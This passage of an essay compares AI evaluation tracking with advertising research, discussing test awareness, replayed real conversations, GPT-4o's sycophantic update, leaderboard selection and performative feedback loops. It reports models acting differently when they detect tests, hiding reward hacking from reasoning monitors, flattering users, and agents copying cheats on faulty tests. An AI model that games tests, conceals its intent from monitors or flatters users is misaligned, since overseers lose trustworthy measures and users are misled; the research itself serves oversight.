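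These results are reassuring about Kaplan's comparisons, but they do not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, because nearly all the questions looked like tests. Kaplan also cites research in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved on chat tests while it continued to misbehave as an agent. A model can therefore behave differently in tests than in use without detecting that it is being tested, because the test resembles its training.

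Other studies found larger effects, which sometimes made the model look worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models which detect a test may try harder to pass it, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests because no real harm seems possible. Researchers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

In November 2026, peralice tested two Anthropic models on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In some runs, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

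| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |

A tracker would have shown a fall of 23 points between the models using the version without the line, and 46 points using the version with the line. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the wording that had seemed most telling in an earlier experiment, so the effect on other tasks may be smaller. The trap was also obvious enough that Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised it without being told, and the model did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring rule.

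Test awareness damages a tracker most when it changes between versions. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both give unsafe answers to 10% of real requests, but to only 2% of requests they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the tracker's questions as tests, its measured rate is 8.4%. If the new one recognises 60%, its rate is 5.2%. The measured rate falls by more than a third, although users are no safer. A constant bias would have cancelled out when the versions were compared, as it does in a rotating panel.

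Something similar may now be happening with AI models. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on its newest models. According to the report's overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, on the view that tests become more misleading as models improve. That is possible, but the scores would look the same if awareness had made no difference. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes counts of how often it states such awareness less trustworthy. OpenAI had already warned, in a September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does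 not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on awareness.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

A tracker could estimate the effect in every wave by adding a line like peralice's to a random half of its questions. A growing gap between the answers to the two halves would be a sign that the trend was no longer reliable. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because the extra line would make no difference to a model that already recognised every question as a test.

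### Tests made from real conversations

A more direct remedy is to use prompts taken from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a real conversation with an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what it has done. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the pre-release forecast.

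Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations on three measures, using GPT-5.2. One measure is metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a model's work will be graded or overseen.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the exchange a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model engages in metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
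| The model says it is being tested for alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. OpenAI keeps two of the ordinary tests private, but the detector recognised those too, mostly from their format. Keeping a test private therefore helps prevent its answers from leaking but doesn't stop a detector from recognising it. The detector's few mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so it would sometimes flag even a perfectly realistic test.

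That need not bias the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that if a task makes a model suspicious both in a test and in real use, the model's behaviour in the test is still representative. Suspicion can bias the results when it arises only in the test, for example because the files or tools look artificial. The institute checks for this using recordings of its staff's work in Claude Code.

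### How good were the forecasts?

When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, replayed conversations were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. This is strong evidence that realistic prompts track changes in misbehaviour better than difficult ones do.

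The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar problem when they compared ChatGPT's website with its API.

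In the same study, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Comparing one wave before an update with one wave after it can therefore be misleading.

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and a new model can't safely repeat the work on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses those systems would have given, with access to the original files and past results. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They tested this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and OpenAI has since included forecasts from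 such sessions in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

### The privacy cost

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed names and other identifying details, and the researchers reported only totals. But the method needs the wording of each conversation, because a summary would not look like real use, so someone who describes an unusual illness or a dispute at work may be recognisable without a name. Agreeing to let a company use conversations to improve its products is also not quite the same as agreeing to have a private conversation replayed to an unreleased model.

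The privacy rules also make the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues left out all business accounts and temporary chats, where people may be more likely to discuss sensitive subjects.

Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts made from these older conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but not by enough to judge a single update.

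Advertisers' meters and scanner panels also reduce the influence of questioning. The closest AI equivalent is checking a released model's replies to real users, as Williams and colleagues do after each release. Replaying conversations also allows two models to be compared on exactly the same conversations, whereas a household can't live through the same week twice with different commercials. However, a meter records what people do next. Replayed replies aren't sent to users, so they can't show whether a user would have followed the advice.

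### Which remedies work on models?

A fresh sample of people is useful because earlier interviews haven't influenced them. A new session with a model isn't affected by the last conversation, but every copy of the model shares the same training. If that training included a tracker's answers, or taught the model to behave well in anything that looks like a test, all the copies will have the same bias. Questioning 10,000 of them would reduce the random error but not the bias. A rival company's model would not be a proper control either, because it differs in many other ways and may have learned from the same websites.

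Rotation and limits on length of service help if researchers apply them to questions instead of respondents. A tracker could replace a quarter of its private questions in each wave and retire any that became public, using the remaining questions to link one wave to the next. This would limit the damage from leaks, but a model could still recognise new questions as tests if they were written in the same exam-like style.

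The most promising way to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested is the one closest to passive measurement, but it requires access to real conversations. Providers have millions of recent ones, while outside researchers have to rely on volunteers, public collections or their own staff's work. Researchers can check how well their results match ordinary use only if the provider publishes its own rates.

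## What happens when the results are used to change the system

Acting on the results can change a respondent's later answers much more than the questioning itself, which may change them a little. AI providers can make such changes faster and more directly than advertisers can.

### From survey to campaign, and from rating to model

In advertising, an agency interviews consumers and writes a report for the brand manager. If awareness has stalled, the manager may move money to another commercial or commission a new one, which can take months to air. The manager uses the results to change the advertising but can't directly change the consumers who were interviewed. The next interviews show how consumers respond to the new advertising.

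An AI provider can change the system it is monitoring, sometimes within days. In January 2026 Anthropic removed a fault from Claude Code two days after introducing it. Ratings that measure one version can also influence the next without a report or a manager in between. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and OpenAI has trained models on these ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

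On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to the way the company trains its models. OpenAI rates a model's replies to a prompt using several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and then trains the model to make the highly rated kind more likely.

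For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.58. Now suppose the company adds two more signals with the same weight and scores as the clicks. Any one of the three would leave the honest reply ahead, but together they make up 60% of the total, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

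The combined update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company called this version HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return every day. OpenAI had been following such figures since 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought.

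The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. The two accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI wrote a week after the release that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some said the model felt slightly off, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say OpenAI put the favourable test results ahead of the testers' doubts. They also say its release process had no sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

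Complaints began immediately. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, known as GG and released in late March, which took about 24 hours. GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A tracker that used GG as its baseline would have shown the April fault disappearing after the rollback, but would not have revealed the older problem.

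OpenAI then promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates. It also considered an extra trial with volunteers before some releases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

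A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would still have favoured the faulty version, because satisfaction rose with the fault. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but OpenAI was measuring the wrong outcome. Rarer harms were also hard to detect in a small test. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 people in each group would include about 70 such users per group, and the rate would have to rise by nearly half before the test would usually detect the increase.

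Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot show how much harm HH did, because it was in use for only a few days and nobody knows how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

The same pressure returned in the autumn. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. It is normal for a company to want more users, but one that chooses updates by how often people return can bring back flattery even if it doesn't train on thumbs-up ratings.

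### Goodhart's law and the best of 27 models

Thumbs-up clicks were a useful sign of a good reply until OpenAI trained models on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, has faced the same criticism. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions privately and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

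When a company picks the best of many scores, that score will partly reflect luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to keep only the higher score can benefit from noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points. If a company submitted 27 identical models with errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about 22 points above the models' true level.

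Arena estimates this benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is lower, probably because more votes make each score more precise. The benefit also fades as new visitors vote after the release. Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena rightly objects that these figures come from a simulation whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

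New votes correct scores that were high by luck, but if one of the 27 versions wins because it is more cheerful or flattering, it will keep its high score. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference. The site then added the publicly available version separately. Arena sees helping companies find their best models as a benefit, which is reasonable if visitors vote for the answers that serve them best. GPT-4o's popularity in A/B tests is a reason to doubt that they do. Willison also objected that the site's early replies did not address companies' ability to try dozens of versions and hide the losing scores.

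Companies can also train on Chatbot Arena's questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the result is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena. This does not settle the argument, because a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two measures.

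Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Some of them work at Cohere, which has models on the site. Arena instead plans to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The new votes would correct for a version that scored well by luck, but not for companies selecting versions that please voters.

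Advertisers can make the same mistake when they pre-test ten rough commercials and air the one with the highest score. That commercial will probably do somewhat worse in the tracker. The tracker result is fairer because it comes from new respondents, whose answers played no part in choosing the commercial.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a measure became a target by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company says that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, which researchers also call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

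| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that checked only for suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

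Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial model. But the result fits an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the model's reasoning to its training reward, and under strong training pressure the model kept cheating but concealed its intent.

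### Keeping some measures out of training

Google cites its accident to show why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Providers could also keep other measures they need for monitoring out of training. For example, a company could train on thumbs-up clicks but judge each update by interviewing a random sample of users a month later, and never train on the interviews.

Keeping a measure out of the training data is not enough if the company still selects models that score well on it. OpenAI's sycophancy tests can stop a bad release, but engineers who know the questions may adjust a model until it passes. The company would then need a second set of questions that those engineers have not seen. It could also use that second set only to stop a release, not to choose among acceptable versions. This limits how much the company selects for the measure while still letting it act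 on a bad result.

### When a product changes the people who judge it

Even a measure that nobody games can mislead if the product changes its users. People who spend months with a flattering chatbot may come to expect flattery and give lower ratings to an honest one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) describes such feedback loops mathematically. A prediction or model is performative if using it changes the population it is later judged on.

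Suppose a company retrains its model on data from people who used the previous version. If θₜ stands for the settings of version t, and D(θₜ) for the population that results from using it, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Risk is the average error of a model on a given population. Each version is therefore the best one for the users its predecessor produced, but those users change again once they have the new version. Retraining settles if it reaches a version that remains the best choice after people have adapted to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition that guarantees this as

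ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the population shifts when the model changes by one unit. The error must rise increasingly steeply as the model moves away from its best setting, and γ is the minimum rate at which the slope increases. β limits how much the slope can change when the model or the data change. Put simply, people's reactions must be weak enough for each correction to be smaller than the last.

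Suppose the company wants its chatbot's answers to have the length that users prefer, and it measures error as half the squared difference between the two. Users want 100 words plus some fraction of the length they are used to, and that fraction is ε. In this example γ and β are both 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. The table shows the length of each version's answers, in words:

| Version | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
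|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 190 | 210 |
| 3 | 175 | 271 | 331 |
| 4 | 188 | 344 | 464 |
| 5 | 194 | 410 | 611 |
| Eventually | 200 | 1,000 | Grows without limit |

The first company's answers soon reach a steady length. The second company's also settle, but at ten times the original length, and the third's never settle. During the first few updates the second and third look much alike, so a tracker would have trouble telling them apart.

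A system can settle under retraining and still serve its users badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the point where retraining settles can be the worst available. This could happen to a tutoring chatbot. Suppose it sets exercises of difficulty θ, and its pupils' ability, z, settles at 0.75θ because harder work improves it. Let the value of a lesson be zθ − θ²/2, which, for a given ability, is highest when difficulty matches ability.

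With exercises at 100 and pupils at 75, a lesson is worth 2,500. Cutting the difficulty to 75 immediately raises the value to about 2,800, so the change would look like an improvement in a short A/B test. But the pupils' ability then falls to about 56, and the value to about 1,400. The next retraining cuts the difficulty to 56, which again raises the value briefly before it falls. The condition for settling holds, since ε is 0.75, which is less than γ/β at 1, and the process settles at zero difficulty and zero ability. Leaving the exercises at 100 would have been better. A long holdout would show this, because pupils who kept the old exercises would stay ahead.

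*Outside the Echo Chamber* also cites a bound on how far the settling point can be from the best one. The bound is small when the population hardly responds to the model. The guarantee that retraining will settle depends on assumptions that commercial AI may break. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without enough curvature, retraining can fail to settle even if people respond very weakly. Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots, usually lack that curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that they can still settle under different assumptions about how the population responds. Thresholds are another difficulty because they make responses jump, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. If a safety filter refuses every request with a risk score above 0.8, moving a request from 0.79 to 0.81 could abruptly send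 its author to another chatbot.

The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting a chatbot's future. A provider could estimate ε by giving random groups of users different versions of the chatbot for several months. If one group gets answers of 100 words and the other 150, and their preferred lengths end up 25 words apart, ε is about 0.5.

Advertising also changes its audience, usually on purpose. A campaign that raises awareness from 40% to 60% leaves fewer unaware people for the next one to reach, and advertisers who always offer discounts may teach customers to wait for them. But in a traditional campaign, a manager decides months later how to respond. Online advertising is closer to the AI loop because the platform's software keeps learning whom to target. In the imaginary jewellery campaign aimed at women, the software would collect little evidence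 about which men might have bought something.

### Chatbots that learn from pages written with AI

A chatbot can also change the web pages it later relies on. The Washington Post reported in October 2026 that chatbots were citing websites written with AI. If someone publishes an article that a chatbot wrote, another chatbot may find it through web search and repeat any mistakes in it.

Suppose 10% of the pages about a new tax rule are wrong. A chatbot answers each question from one page chosen at random, and when the page is right, it still makes a mistake 5% of the time. Its answers are therefore wrong 14.5% of the time. If people publish those answers as new pages until the number of pages doubles, 12.3% of all pages are wrong, and the chatbot's error rate rises to 16.6%. After another doubling, it reaches 18.7%, even though the chatbot still adds its own mistakes at the same 5% rate.

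A tracker would show this as a steady decline in the product. To look for the cause, researchers could put the same questions to a fixed version without web search and save copies of the pages the searching version cites. They should also be careful about treating agreement between chatbots as confirmation, because several may have used pages that trace back to a single AI-written error. The loop can also reduce errors, for example when chatbots start to cite a fact checker's correction.

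### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work together can change one another's behaviour without retraining. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

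With one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label was only part of the cause. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated, perhaps because the record showed them working code that would pass.

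Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

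The effect did not appear on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a new agent took over with written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had started with an empty record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

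A tracker that tests one agent at a time could still be badly wrong about how agents behave in a team. It might report a cheating rate of 7% for a model that almost always cheats after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations.

Spread between agents also breaks the usual assumption that respondents are independent. If the correlation within a network were only 0.05, the 3,072 agents in Vaid's 12 networks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Researchers should therefore compare whole teams and randomise updates by team, just as they would randomise by company for human users. People influence one another's opinions of brands too, but a national survey reduces the problem by choosing respondents who mostly don't know each other.

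The loops differ in how fast they work and in who has to act:

| Loop | Speed | Who acts | Does advertising have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey results lead to a new campaign | Weeks to months | The brand manager | Yes |
| A fault report leads to a repair | Hours to days | The provider's engineers | Partly: an advertiser can quickly withdraw an advertisement, but a new one takes longer |
| Users' ratings train the next version | One update at a time; GPT-4o had five major ones in its first year | The provider, through automated training | No: nobody retrains consumers on their answers |
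| Scores decide which version to release | Days to weeks | The provider | Yes, when advertisers choose commercials by pre-test |
| A product changes its users' expectations | Probably weeks to years | The users, as they adapt | Yes, often on purpose |
| Chatbots use pages written with AI | As fast as search tools find new pages | Publishers and chatbots | Partly, when news reports or customers repeat a claim |
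| Agents copy a cheat | One round of work | The agents, without human involvement | Partly, through word of mouth, but usually more slowly |
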